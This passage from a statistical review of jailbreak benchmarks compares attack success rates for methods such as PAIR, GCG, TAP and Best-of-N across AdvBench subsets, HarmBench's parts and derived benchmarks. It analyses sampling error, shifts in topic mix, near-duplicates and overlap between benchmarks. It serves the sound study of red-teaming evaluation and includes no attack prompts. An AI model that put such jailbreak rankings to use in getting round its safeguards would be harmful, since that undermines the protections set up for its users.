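| CodeChameleon | 43.19 | 46.80 | 4 | 3 |
| AutoDAN | 38.04 | 35.60 | 5 | 5 |
| GPTFuzzer | 30.71 | 26.00 | 6 | 7 |
| TAP | 26.34 | 29.60 | 7 | 6 |
| DeepInception | 24.02 | 22.80 | 8 | 9 |
| DRA | 19.54 | 18.00 | 9 | 10 |
| PAIR | 18.22 | 23.60 | 10 | 8 |
| GCG | 11.03 | 11.60 | 11 | 12 |
| Base64 | 9.57 | 8.00 | 12 | 15 |
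| MAC | 9.38 | 14.00 | 13 | 11 |
| COLD-Attack | 8.50 | 10.00 | 14 | 13 |
| ArtPrompt | 7.28 | 8.40 | 15 | 14 |

ReNeLLM beats CodeChameleon by 2.4 points on the full list but loses to it by 4.4 points on the 50. GPTFuzzer and TAP also switch order, and PAIR moves from below DeepInception and DRA on the full list to above both on the 50. But 97 of the 105 possible pairs of attacks rank the same way on both lists, and the top two attacks stay more than 30 points ahead of the rest.

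Large gaps between attacks persist in other tests too. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports intervals from a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the prompts at random from the original list and recomputes the score. The paper's main ranking was stable, and its own attack also led on a second benchmark, HarmBench. A subset is probably good enough to tell a strong attack from a weak one, but it is much less reliable for choosing between attacks with similar scores.

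Papers often emphasize which attack came second, though. Across *FlipAttack*'s eight models and all 520 requests, ReNeLLM averages 56.64% and CodeChameleon 56.60%, a lead of about two successes in 4,160 attempts. Liu and colleagues therefore call ReNeLLM the runner-up and report a 22.33-point improvement over it. On the 50 requests, CodeChameleon leads ReNeLLM by 61.75% to 54.50%.

Large changes on individual models can also cancel out in the average. From the 520-request list to the 50-request subset, Sugar-Coated Poison's ASR falls from 89.23% to 66.00% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and rises from 46.15% to 68.00% on Llama 3.1 405B. Its five-model average moves by only 0.27 points, so the average alone would make the subset look like an excellent stand-in for the full list.

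### Sampling error

One reason for the differences is chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark as a random sample from a larger population of questions, much as Chouldechova and colleagues do. Suppose an attack would succeed on a share p of that population. Each request then scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent requests divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and p:

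standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For an attack that succeeds half the time, the standard error of the measured success rate is 7.1 percentage points with 50 requests and 2.2 points with 520. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a measured rate of 50% on 50 requests is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36% to 64%.

An average over five models is steadier than a score on one. If a request's outcomes on different models were independent, the standard error of the difference between two attacks' averages would be about 3 points on the 50 requests and 1 point on the full 520. CodeChameleon's lead of 4.4 points on the 50 would then be about one and a half standard errors, and TAP's lead of 3.6 points over GPTFuzzer about one. In practice, a request that one model refuses is more likely to fail on the others too, which makes these leads even less convincing.

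When two systems face the same questions, Miller recommends taking the difference on each question and computing the standard error of those differences. Requests that are easy or hard for both attacks then largely cancel out. This method needs the outcome for every request, but the two papers' tables contain only percentages.

The formula is also unreliable near 0% and 100%. On the 50 requests, 11 of the 13 earlier attacks scored zero against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the formula gives them a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. But an attack with a true success rate of 5.8% would fail on all 50 requests in about one test out of 20, and four of those 11 attacks did succeed on some requests in the full list. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the standard method usually makes error bars far too small when a benchmark has fewer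 than a few hundred items, and they recommend alternatives designed for small samples.

### Changed topic weights

Chance would matter less with a longer list, but a difference in topics would not go away. Divide the requests into topics such as fraud, malware and physical harm. If topic c makes up a share w_c of the list and the attack succeeds on a share p_c of its requests, then

ASR = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

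where k is the number of topics.

Choosing a subset of requests can reverse the ranking of two attacks if it changes the share of requests in each category. Suppose one attack succeeds on 90% of fraud requests and 30% of everything else, while a rival succeeds on 50% of both. If 40% of the requests concern fraud, the first attack scores 54% overall and beats the rival's 50%. It drops to 42% and ranks below the rival if only 20% do.

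Success rates vary by topic. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the requests into seven categories, FlipAttack did well on malware, fraud and illegal activity but reached only 69.55% on physical harm. Chao and colleagues changed the weight of topics in the overall rate when they removed near-duplicates, which may explain part of the difference between the two columns in the table.

Choosing requests by difficulty has a more direct effect. *JULI* (Wang, Hu and Wagner, 2025) made a hard subset from the 26 AdvBench requests that drew the least harmful responses from two small models. A low score on such a list is partly a result of how the requests were chosen, so it should not be quoted as an ordinary AdvBench result.

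### Near-duplicates and the effective sample size

The standard error formula treats every request as independent. Near-duplicates will often succeed or fail together, so the second one adds little information. For groups of m requests whose outcomes have a correlation r, survey statisticians use

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If r = 0, near-duplicates behave like unrelated requests and all n count. If r = 1, each group counts as a single request.

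The formula follows from the variance of a sum. The sum of m outcomes in a group, each with variance v, has variance mv plus rv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, which comes to mv(1 + (m − 1)r). The variance of the score is therefore 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent requests, the same as if n were smaller by that factor.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on math problems made by filling templates with different names and numbers. Over repeated draws, scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The correlation between variants of one template was about 0.74. In a set of programming tasks grouped by software project, the correlation within a project was about 0.04.

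The right value of r for AdvBench is unknown. If its 520 requests come in groups of five, a rough guess based on the duplication that Golchin and Wetter measured, the effective sample size is about 450 with r = 0.04 but only about 131 with r = 0.74. At the higher value, the standard error at p = 0.5 would be 4.4 points, double the 2.2 points for 520 independent requests, and ReNeLLM's full-list lead over CodeChameleon would shrink from about 2.6 standard errors to 1.3.

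In a hand-picked list of 50 requests with few near-duplicates, most of the requests add independent information. The full list of 520 still gives a more precise score, but its advantage may be closer to that of 131 requests over 50 than that of 520 over 50.

The simple formula underestimated the increase in Qiu's math test by about a fifth, because it ignores that the problems were drawn from a small pool without replacement. Qiu also found that a changing mix of topics can look just like duplication. On another set of math problems, grouping by subject and difficulty seemed to show strong clustering, but the extra variation disappeared once every draw had the same mix. Correcting for both topics and duplicates may therefore count the same variation twice.

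### A 23-point drop on one model

Sampling error can explain most of the differences between the two lists. Among the 65 pairs of scores for earlier attacks, the largest gap is less than 14 points, and most of the gaps are within two standard errors. Sugar-Coated Poison's drop on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 89.23% to 66.00%, is much harder to explain this way.

If the 50 requests were a random selection, the standard error would be √(0.8923 × 0.1077/50), or 4.4 points, and the drop would be more than five standard errors. The attack failed on 56 of the 520 requests and on 17 of the 50. A random 50 would contain five or six of the 56 failures on average, and only about one selection in 400,000 would contain 17 or more. Chance should produce some unusual gaps among the two tables' 75 pairs of scores for the five shared models, but not one this large.

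Near-duplicates could explain it only if the 50 requests were so repetitive that they amounted to about seven independent ones. The 50 also don't seem unusually hard for Claude, because two other scores rose slightly between the 520 requests and the 50, FlipAttack's from 86.54% to 88.00% and CodeChameleon's from 20.77% to 22.00%. That evidence is weaker if Wu, Xiong and colleagues tested their own attack on a different 50.

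The rise on Llama 3.1 405B, about three standard errors, makes a single explanation harder still. A change that made the whole test stricter should have lowered both scores. Several other things could differ between the two tests:

- **The requests.** An unidentified selection could contain topics that Claude refuses and Llama does not.
- **The attack's configuration.** On all 520 requests, Wu, Xiong and colleagues tried four configurations, which scored 57.88%, 71.35%, 82.88% and 89.23% against Claude. A score of 66% fits easily within that range. But the best of the four reached only 46.15% against Llama, so configuration alone does not explain the 68%.
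- **The number of attempts.** Their attack can try each request up to three times. If each attempt worked 66% of the time independently of the others, two attempts would be enough to reach 88%.
- **The judge.** Both tests used GPT-4, but a change in its instructions or in the threshold for success would matter. When He and Li scored one attack on 50 AdvBench requests, the ASR was 8% with GPT-4 as the judge and 50% with another model, Llama Guard.
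- **A mistake in one of the tables.** A mistyped or misplaced number could produce a gap of any size.

A change of settings can have an effect this large. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on the 50 requests from Chao and colleagues. On the model Vicuna, an attack based on rewriting beat DeepInception by 32 points. When they allowed each attack at most five responses per request and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, it lost to DeepInception by 50 points. The requests, model and judge were the same.

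## HarmBench and its parts

Unlike AdvBench, HarmBench has official subsets. Mazeika and colleagues sorted its 510 behaviors into four kinds and assigned each behavior to a validation or test set. The subsets differ a great deal, so papers that use HarmBench may run different tests, and some give only the benchmark's name without saying which subset they used.

### Four kinds of behavior and two sets

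The 200 standard behaviors are bare requests, like those in AdvBench. Each of the 100 contextual behaviors comes with a supporting passage, such as a voter's profile for a request to write political disinformation aimed at her. The 100 copyright behaviors ask for the text of copyrighted books or song lyrics. The other 110 are multimodal and pair a request with an image. People who test text-only models omit these and use the remaining 400.

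The validation set is for developing an attack or a defense, and the test set is for measuring how well it works. Mazeika and colleagues forbid tuning a method on the test behaviors or on others with the same meaning. They chose the validation set by sampling separately from each combination of kind and topic (stratified sampling), then adjusted it by hand.

| Kind | Validation | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
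| Standard | 41 | 159 | 200 |
| Contextual | 19 | 81 | 100 |
| Copyright | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| *All text* | *80* | *320* | *400* |
| Multimodal | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| *Everything* | *100* | *410* | *510* |

The HarmBench paper gives 40 standard and 20 contextual behaviors for the validation set, but its results fit 41 and 19. For example, it reports a score of 90.2% on the standard validation behaviors, which matches 37 out of 41 but no number of successes out of 40. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a paper on jailbreaks and safety training, also counts 41 standard behaviors.

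The paper's scores for one attack, TAP-Transfer, fit a total of 398 text behaviors instead of 400, so two seem to be missing from that test.

### The competition set that came before

HarmBench's standard behaviors come partly from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the 2023 NeurIPS conference. The competition's track on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) had its own set of harmful behaviors.

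According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), that set "was later extended and re-released in HarmBench". Mazeika and colleagues describe a looser connection, writing that they modeled the standard behaviors on existing datasets, including the competition's set and AdvBench. A set modeled on another need not keep any of its items, as an extension normally would.

Neither account gives the number of items carried over. Mazeika and colleagues counted 99 unique behaviors in the competition set, so at most about half of the standard behaviors could come from it. They counted 58 in AdvBench, far fewer than the 207 groups that Golchin and Wetter found with embeddings. Mazeika and colleagues removed duplicates partly by hand and may have treated more requests as rewordings of the same behavior.

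Mazeika and colleagues also based HarmBench's criteria for a successful response on the competition's instructions to human labelers. They describe the competition as the only earlier evaluation of automated attacks with an official set of held-out behaviors.

### Why the parts are not interchangeable

Mazeika and colleagues score the standard and contextual behaviors with a version of Llama 2 that they trained as a classifier. The classifier counts a response as a success if the model carried out the behavior or clearly tried to. Malware that doesn't run still counts, because the benchmark is meant to measure willingness rather than skill.

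For copyright behaviors, the response must contain the protected text, and an attempt to reproduce it is not enough. The scoring program splits both the original work and the response into overlapping chunks, computes a hash (a short code) from each chunk, and compares the hashes using a method that tolerates slight differences. Mazeika and colleagues chose this stricter rule because a song in the style of the original is hard to tell apart from a failed attempt to recite it.

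A copyright score therefore depends on what the model has memorized as well as on what it refuses. Koala 7B, an early open model, scored 0% on the copyright behaviors under all 16 methods in the paper. It complied with 49.5% of the standard behaviors when simply asked, so the 0% was hardly due to caution. In the Qwen family, the copyright score for plain requests rose from 4% at 7 billion parameters to 10% at 14 billion and 26% at 72 billion, while the score on standard behaviors stayed between 7% and 9.5%.

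Contextual behaviors differ from standard ones mainly in how often models comply. Averaged across the paper's models, plain requests succeeded on 46.2% of the contextual behaviors and 23.9% of the standard ones. The contextual successes may also matter more. One HarmBench author searched Google for up to ten minutes per behavior and found the same help for half of 20 sampled AdvBench behaviors but for none of 20 contextual ones.

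The classifier is also somewhat less reliable on contextual behaviors. It matched human labels on 94.5% of responses to standard behaviors and 90.5% of responses to contextual ones.

### One model's score on five lists

Because Mazeika and colleagues published separate results for each kind and each set, it is possible to see how a single test changes with the choice of part. When they ran Zou's attack, GCG, on the model Vicuna 7B, it succeeded on 180 of the standard behaviors, 80 of the contextual ones and 2 of the copyright ones. On all the text behaviors, this gives

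ASR = (180 + 80 + 2)/400 = 65.5%

On the standard behaviors alone, the attack success rate is 180/200, or 90%. The table also includes the plain-request scores of R2D2, a model that Mazeika and colleagues trained to resist attacks.

| List | Behaviors | Vicuna 7B under GCG (%) | R2D2, plain requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text | 400 | 65.5 | 14.2 |
| Text test set | 320 | 65.9 | 15.0 |
| Standard | 200 | 90.0 | 1.0 |
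| Standard test set | 159 | 89.9 | 1.3 |
| Text validation set | 80 | 63.7 | 11.3 |

Both scores barely change when the list shrinks from 400 behaviors to 320, or from 200 to 159, because Mazeika and colleagues kept the proportions nearly equal when they split the benchmark. The lists of 400, 320 and 80 are all about half standard, a quarter contextual and a quarter copyright behaviors. Scores on the 80-behavior list are a few points lower, which is within the sampling error for such a short list.

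Dropping the contextual and copyright behaviors has a much larger effect, and its direction depends on the model. Vicuna's ASR rises by about 24 points because almost none of the copyright attempts succeeded. R2D2's ASR falls from 14.2% to 1.0% because 48 of its 57 failures to refuse were on contextual behaviors. A reader who saw only the standard score would think R2D2 refuses nearly all harmful requests, but it complied with almost half of the contextual ones.

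The choice of part can also reverse a ranking. Under the PAIR attack on the 400 text behaviors, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had an ASR of 39.3% and the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had 35.0%, so GPT-3.5 looks safer. On the 200 standard behaviors, GPT-4 looks slightly safer, with 38.5% against 41.0% for GPT-3.5, but that gap is only five behaviors and could easily be chance. Most of the gap on the full 400 comes from the copyright behaviors, where the attack succeeded 14 times on GPT-4 and once on GPT-3.5. That difference may partly reflect how much text each model has memorized rather than how safe it is.

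The HarmBench paper itself once mixes results from two of its parts, in a small table comparing R2D2 with three other models under GCG. The other models' scores match the 320-item results, but R2D2's 5.5% matches the 400-item result, and its score on the 320 items was 6.3%. The error matters little here because the two lists have nearly the same make-up.

### What papers mean by "HarmBench"

Several papers clearly state that they use the 159 standard test behaviors. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports its main results on them and uses the 41 standard validation behaviors to choose settings, as Mazeika and colleagues intended. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, specify 159 direct requests from the test set and note that these exclude the copyright and contextual behaviors. *StructTransform* (2025) gives the number and explains that these behaviors represent common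 red-teaming scenarios. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes the whole reduction from 320 text items to 159 and cites Hughes and colleagues as the precedent.

Even when a paper clearly states which subset of HarmBench it used, people who quote the result may leave that out. The introduction to *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reports an ASR of 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet "using queries from HarmBench", but the number of queries, 159, appears only in the next section. Anyone who copies the result into a table will probably label it "HarmBench" and list it beside scores from tests that include copyright behaviors.

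A paper can also use HarmBench's behaviors but score the responses differently. Hughes and colleagues had GPT-4o grade responses with HarmBench's instructions, then checked the apparent successes by hand. They counted any information relevant to the request as a success, even if incomplete, whereas HarmBench's criteria exclude vague or very short answers.

Words such as "full" and "entire" do little to identify which part of HarmBench a paper used. *Badllama 3* (2024), a paper on removing a model's safety training, uses all 200 standard behaviors for its main result. It reasonably ignores the split, because its method does not train on HarmBench, and leaves out copyright, because those scores partly measure a model's ability. But it also mentions its "full HarmBench results" after setting aside the multimodal and contextual behaviors, so "full" can mean at most the 300 standard and copyright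 behaviors. He and Li also use 300 behaviors, but their list has the contextual behaviors in place of the copyright ones.

When a paper doesn't state how many HarmBench items it used, readers can sometimes work out the number from the scores, though this is harder if the scores are rounded to whole percentages. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* calls its list "HarmBench Text-Test", which suggests the 320 text items in the test set. The reported scores confirm this, since 6.88% is 22 out of 320 and 70.31% is 225 out of 320.

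| Behaviors | Contents | Where the list is in use |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | All text | He and Li, as an extra check |
| 320 | Text test set | *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* |
| 300 | Standard and contextual | He and Li, as an extra check |
| Up to 300 | Standard and copyright | *Badllama 3*, for its "full" results |
| 200 | Standard | *Badllama 3*, for its main result |
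| 159 | Standard test set | *WildTeaming at Scale*; Hughes and colleagues; *StructTransform*; *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* |
| 80 | Text validation set | He and Li, for their main results |
| 41 | Standard validation set | *WildTeaming at Scale*, for choosing settings |

Promptfoo's *HarmBench Plugin*, a documentation page for a tool that tests language models, describes the dataset as 400 behaviors, including copyright violations. A company that runs the tool on its default set and compares the score with a published result on the 159 standard behaviors is comparing scores from two different tests.

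Some descriptions of HarmBench don't identify which part they mean. The data section of *Layer-Wise Perturbations via Sparse Autoencoders for Adversarial Text Generation* (2025), for example, specifies neither a part nor a number of items. It describes the benchmark as focusing on "the detection and classification of harmful content", which sounds more like HarmBench's classifier than its list of requests.

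That description could also refer to another dataset. Mazeika and colleagues had people label about 600 model responses to check their classifier, and they call this collection a validation set too. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) uses 596 of these labeled responses to test judges and calls them the "classifier validation set". But if a paper said only "the HarmBench validation set", a reader could not tell whether the items were requests or responses.

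The same vagueness about training data can make test results hard to interpret. One of the attack models in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* had already been trained on HarmBench. The paper doesn't specify which part, so readers can't tell whether the model had seen any of the 159 test behaviors during training.

### Is HarmBench-80 a new selection?

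He and Li report their main results on "HarmBench-80", which they identify as the text validation split that comes with HarmBench. That split has 41 standard, 19 contextual and 20 copyright behaviors, which add up to 80. It is therefore an official split, although its name resembles that of AdvBench-50, an unofficial subset. The number alone would have been ambiguous, because the test set also contains 80 copyright behaviors.

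Reporting main results on the validation set reverses its intended role. This does no harm if nobody used those behaviors to develop the attack, but the test set would have given readers more assurance. He and Li also repeated some of their tests on all 400 text behaviors, which they call the "full HarmBench test set", although 80 of them are the validation behaviors they had already used.

Their extra check supports the paper's main conclusion. Against GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the stronger version of their attack scored 75% on the 400 behaviors, 69% on the 300 without copyright and 73% on the 80, far above every rival attack on all three sets. The rivals' scores vary more from set to set. Against Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR and another attack, PANDAS, scored almost the same on the 400 behaviors, at 52% and 51%, but on the 80, PAIR scored 80% and PANDAS 49%.

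The choice of behaviors may not be the cause, because He and Li probably scored the copyright behaviors differently from Mazeika and colleagues. PAIR's 52% of 400 behaviors is about 208 successes, and its 43% of the 300 non-copyright behaviors is about 129. The other 79 or so must come from the 100 copyright behaviors. In the original HarmBench results, no attack on any model succeeded on more than 28% of the copyright behaviors, and a small model like Qwen2.5-7B is unlikely to have memorized so many books and songs. He and Li may have used the ordinary classifier, which counts attempts as successes.

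Even that would not explain all of their results. Against GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, PANDAS scored 23% on the 400 behaviors and 4% on the 300, which implies about 80 successes on the 100 copyright behaviors. Yet it scored 0% on the 80 validation behaviors, 20 of which are copyright ones. A single run could produce both results only if nearly all of the roughly 20 copyright failures were in the validation set. He and Li almost certainly ran or scored the two tests differently, so the gap between the scores cannot show how much the choice of part mattered.

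## Benchmarks assembled from other benchmarks

HarmBench drew on AdvBench and a competition, and later benchmarks have drawn on HarmBench. A model tested on several of them may therefore get some of the same questions twice. How much this matters depends on how many items the benchmarks share, which is much easier to find out for some benchmarks than for others.

### JailbreakBench's results by source

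JailbreakBench calls its list of requests JBB-Behaviors. The list has 100 harmful behaviors, ten in each of ten categories chosen with OpenAI's usage policies in mind. Older datasets had plenty of material for some categories, such as malware, and little for others, such as government decision-making.

The source field reads "AdvBench" for 18 behaviors, "TDC/HarmBench" for 27 and "Original" for 55. "TDC/HarmBench" marks behaviors from the Trojan Detection Challenge that HarmBench later included. The labels don't include row numbers from the older datasets, so readers have to find an original item by searching for its text.

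Chao and colleagues had recorded the sources, so they could report attack success rates for each one. The table leaves out four combinations of model and attack whose success rate was zero for every source.

| Model | Attack | Original, 55 items (%) | AdvBench, 18 items (%) | TDC/HarmBench, 27 items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | PAIR | 58 | 83 | 81 |
| Vicuna | GCG | 80 | 83 | 78 |
| Vicuna | JB-Chat | 84 | 100 | 96 |
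| Vicuna | Prompt with RS | 82 | 100 | 96 |
| Llama-2 | GCG | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama-2 | Prompt with RS | 85 | 100 | 93 |
| GPT-3.5 | PAIR | 65 | 89 | 70 |
| GPT-3.5 | GCG | 47 | 50 | 44 |
| GPT-3.5 | Prompt with RS | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | PAIR | 31 | 28 | 44 |
| GPT-4 | GCG | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-4 | Prompt with RS | 73 | 89 | 81 |

Chao and colleagues consider these rates "relatively consistent" across sources. If they are right, the source of a benchmark's items matters little. But they note that the original behaviors often have lower rates, which they attribute to the sources covering different topics.

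"Relatively consistent" seems a slight overstatement. The original behaviors have the lowest rate in eight of the twelve rows and the highest in none. Converting the percentages back into counts gives 383 successes in 660 attempts on original behaviors (58%) and 365 in 540 on borrowed ones (68%). The two groups are almost equal for GCG, at 33% and 34%, but Prompt with RS succeeded on 94% of the borrowed behaviors and 82% of the original ones.

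The largest gap is for PAIR on Vicuna. PAIR succeeded on 32 of the 55 original behaviors and 37 of the 45 borrowed ones, a difference of 24 percentage points, or about 2.7 standard errors. Testing only the borrowed behaviors would have given an ASR of 82% instead of 69%. But this is the largest gap among twelve comparisons, which all use the same 100 behaviors and so are not independent. AdvBench also contributes only 18 behaviors, so a single one moves its column by more than five points.

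The topic-based explanation is plausible because the original behaviors presumably fill categories that older datasets neglected. JailbreakBench publishes the verdict on each behavior for its attacks, so anyone could check this explanation by comparing original and borrowed behaviors within a category.

### What three other benchmarks took

Souly and colleagues wrote 221 of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts themselves. Of the rest, 25 come from AdvBench, 35 from a 2023 collection called DAN (for "Do Anything Now"), and 32 from other earlier sets. They chose borrowed questions that fit their categories, removed similar ones, dropped any that GPT-4 or Llama-2 70B did not refuse, and checked by hand that the rest were answerable.

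Because of the refusal filter, the 25 AdvBench prompts are not a fair sample of AdvBench. The filter also largely determines how those two models score on plain requests. With no jailbreak, Llama-2 70B scored 0.00 and GPT-4 scored between 0.02 and 0.05 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. These low scores are therefore weak evidence that either model is safer than one that was not used to select the prompts.

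StrongREJECT also has a small official set for researchers on a budget. In an early version of the paper, this set had 50 questions, balanced by category and drawn only from the benchmark's new questions, so it had no known overlap with AdvBench. The later version has 60. *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring* (2024) tests on 60 prompts from the small set and 50 from AdvBench. These two lists may overlap if the later small set includes borrowed questions.

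The StrongREJECT paper reports how many prompts the benchmark borrowed, but you need the dataset to identify the 25 from AdvBench. The later version also appears to cite Chen's 2022 paper for AdvBench in one place.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) borrowed much more loosely for *SORRY-Bench*. They wanted to correct an imbalance in earlier datasets, which had about three times as many items on topics such as fraud as on self-harm. They gathered 3,656 items from what they describe as ten earlier datasets, although they cite eleven papers for them, including those for AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. GPT-4 sorted the items into categories. Nine people then picked ten items for each of 44 categories, rewriting them where necessary and writing new ones where the earlier datasets had too few. The result has 440 instructions, although *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) still describes a version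 with 450.

The rewriting makes origins hard to trace. Xie and colleagues found that 26 of the 440 instructions (5.9%) are identical to an earlier item. They also measured partial overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which treats two texts as sets of words A and B:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity of two texts here is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. By this measure, 75 instructions (17%), including the 26 identical ones, are more than 80% similar to an earlier item. On average, an instruction's closest match is 44.5% similar to it.

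These figures are good evidence that most of the wording is new, but weaker evidence that the goals are new. "Write a guide to baking bread" and "Explain how to bake a loaf" are nearly the same request, yet they share only two of ten distinct words, a similarity of 20%. Xie and colleagues also told their collectors to phrase everything as an instruction, so a borrowed question would have lost some of its original words even if it kept its goal. At least 26 goals were therefore borrowed, and the number could be well above 75.

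*SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is far larger, with 21,318 basic questions. A version of GPT-3.5 that the team had fine-tuned on about 500 harmful questions and answers generated 15,433 of them. The other 5,885 come from existing datasets, including 359 from AdvBench and 93 from DAN. Li, Dong and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing embeddings, then used another model to filter out questions that seemed harmless. In a sample of 458 questions, human checkers judged 96.7% to be unsafe.

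SALAD-Bench includes 359 items from AdvBench. If all of them are behaviors, they make up over two-thirds of AdvBench's 520 behaviors, and SALAD-Bench's duplicate filter was much more lenient than the one that left Golchin and Wetter with 207. But some of the 359 may be harmful strings, because Li, Dong and colleagues give AdvBench's size as 1,100, which must include the strings.

Counts by source can also miss where a question first appeared. SALAD-Bench takes 42 questions from the paper that introduced the GPTFuzzer attack, and Souly and colleagues describe that paper's questions as a selection from earlier sets. A question could have passed through two or three datasets before it reached SALAD-Bench, and the count would include only the last of them.

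| Benchmark | Items | Known borrowings | New material | Record of origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBB-Behaviors | 100 | 18 from AdvBench, 27 from TDC/HarmBench | 55 | A source in every row |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 25 from AdvBench, 35 from DAN, 32 from other sets | 221 | Counts by source in the paper |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 26 identical to earlier items; 75 with over 80% word overlap | The rest, some of it rewritten from earlier items | Overlap totals in the paper |
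| SALAD-Bench | 21,318 | 359 from AdvBench, 93 from DAN, 5,433 from other sets | 15,433, generated by a model | Counts by source in the paper |

AdvBench is an ancestor of all four. SORRY-Bench could have inherited an AdvBench request directly or through StrongREJECT.

### Counting the same request twice

Suppose a paper runs an attack on AdvBench and JBB-Behaviors and averages the two scores. Each of the 520 requests in AdvBench contributes 1/1,040 of the average, or about 0.1%, and each of the 100 behaviors in JBB-Behaviors contributes 1/200, or 0.5%. The 18 shared requests count in both scores, so each has about six times the weight of a request that appears only in AdvBench.

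Now suppose the attack succeeds on all 18 shared requests and on exactly half of everything else. Its scores are

AdvBench: (18 + 251)/520 = 51.7%

JBB-Behaviors: (18 + 41)/100 = 59.0%

The attack's average success rate across the two lists is 55.4%. It succeeded on 310 of the 602 distinct requests in the lists, or 51.5%, so the average is almost four points too high as an estimate of that share.

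Most of that error comes from averaging the two percentages, which gives the 100 behaviors in JBB-Behaviors as much total weight as the 520 in AdvBench. Double counting accounts for less of it. If the 18 requests counted only toward JBB-Behaviors, AdvBench would score 50% and the average would still be 54.5%.

Shared items also make two scores agree more than they otherwise would. If two lists of n₁ and n₂ items share m of them, and all outcomes are independent and equally variable, the correlation between the sampling errors of the two scores is

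correlation = m / √(n₁n₂)

AdvBench and JBB-Behaviors share 18 items. Dividing that by the geometric mean of their sizes gives 18/√(520 × 100), or about 0.08, which is small. The same calculation gives about 0.19 for JBB-Behaviors and the 200 standard behaviors in HarmBench, assuming that all 27 borrowed items are among those 200.

These figures understate the overlap because AdvBench contains repeated behaviors, and Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 unique ones. If the 18 in JBB-Behaviors are all distinct by the same standard, they cover almost a third of those 58. Golchin and Wetter looked for near-duplicates within each dataset, so their results do not measure duplication between datasets.

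Papers often test on several related benchmarks. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) uses StrongREJECT, AdvBench, 400 HarmBench behaviors, JBB-Behaviors and the 550 CatQA questions. Of the 1,883 items in those five lists, up to 70 are known repeats, with 45 in JBB-Behaviors and 25 in StrongREJECT. That is under 4%, so pooling the items would do little harm. But if the five scores were averaged, the 45 borrowed items in JBB-Behaviors alone would carry 9% of the weight.

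*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tests on JBB-Behaviors, SORRY-Bench and a set of 330 instructions, all of which draw partly on older material.

Related benchmarks can give similar results for reasons other than shared items. Xie and colleagues compared published scores for 24 models on SORRY-Bench and four other benchmarks, including HarmBench, SALAD-Bench and StrongREJECT. The results broadly agreed, with Claude and Llama-2 models among the safest and Mistral models among the least safe. Because so few SORRY-Bench instructions are copies, repeated items probably explain little of this agreement. Xie and colleagues warn against comparing the scores directly, because the tests used different settings and measures.

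### Training on one benchmark and testing on another

Shared items cause a different problem when researchers train a method on one benchmark and test it on another to see whether it works on unfamiliar requests. Feng and colleagues trained their attack on a random 80% of AdvBench, which would include about 14 of the 18 AdvBench requests in JBB-Behaviors.

Suppose an attack trained on all of AdvBench succeeds on 90% of requests it has seen and 60% of new ones. Because 18% of the requests in JBB-Behaviors come from AdvBench, the attack's ASR on JBB-Behaviors will be 0.18 × 90% + 0.82 × 60%, or 65.4%. This overstates its success rate on new requests by about five points.

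In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) developed a method for models that write out their reasoning before answering. It adjusts a model's internal state to make both the reasoning and the answer safer. They built it with a pool of about 41,000 prompts from seven sources, including HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. They tested it on 2,000 held-out prompts from the same sources and on a second set, which they call out-of-distribution, from AdvBench, SALAD-Bench and two other datasets.

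AdvBench is an odd choice for an unfamiliar source, because the first pool already contains up to 43 of its requests through JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. SALAD-Bench and StrongREJECT also took questions from DAN, so they may share up to 35 more prompts.

Li, Hou and colleagues removed near-duplicates, using a fast method based on Jaccard similarity, before splitting off the held-out prompts, so a request that JailbreakBench copied from HarmBench should not appear on both sides of that split. They describe applying the same procedure to the out-of-distribution prompts, but they do not mention comparing the two pools with each other. They write that they kept the sources disjoint, but the pools may still share prompts even though their datasets have different names.

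Leakage is possible but not established, and it is unlikely to explain the results. On the out-of-distribution set, the method reduced the number of unsafe reasoning traces or answers by 83 to 284, depending on the model and stage. The 78 possible shared prompts would account for almost all of the smallest reduction only if all of them were in the test set and changed from unsafe to safe. That is very unlikely, since SALAD-Bench alone has over 21,000 questions to draw from. The method also uses averages over many prompts, which a few dozen copies would usually change very little.

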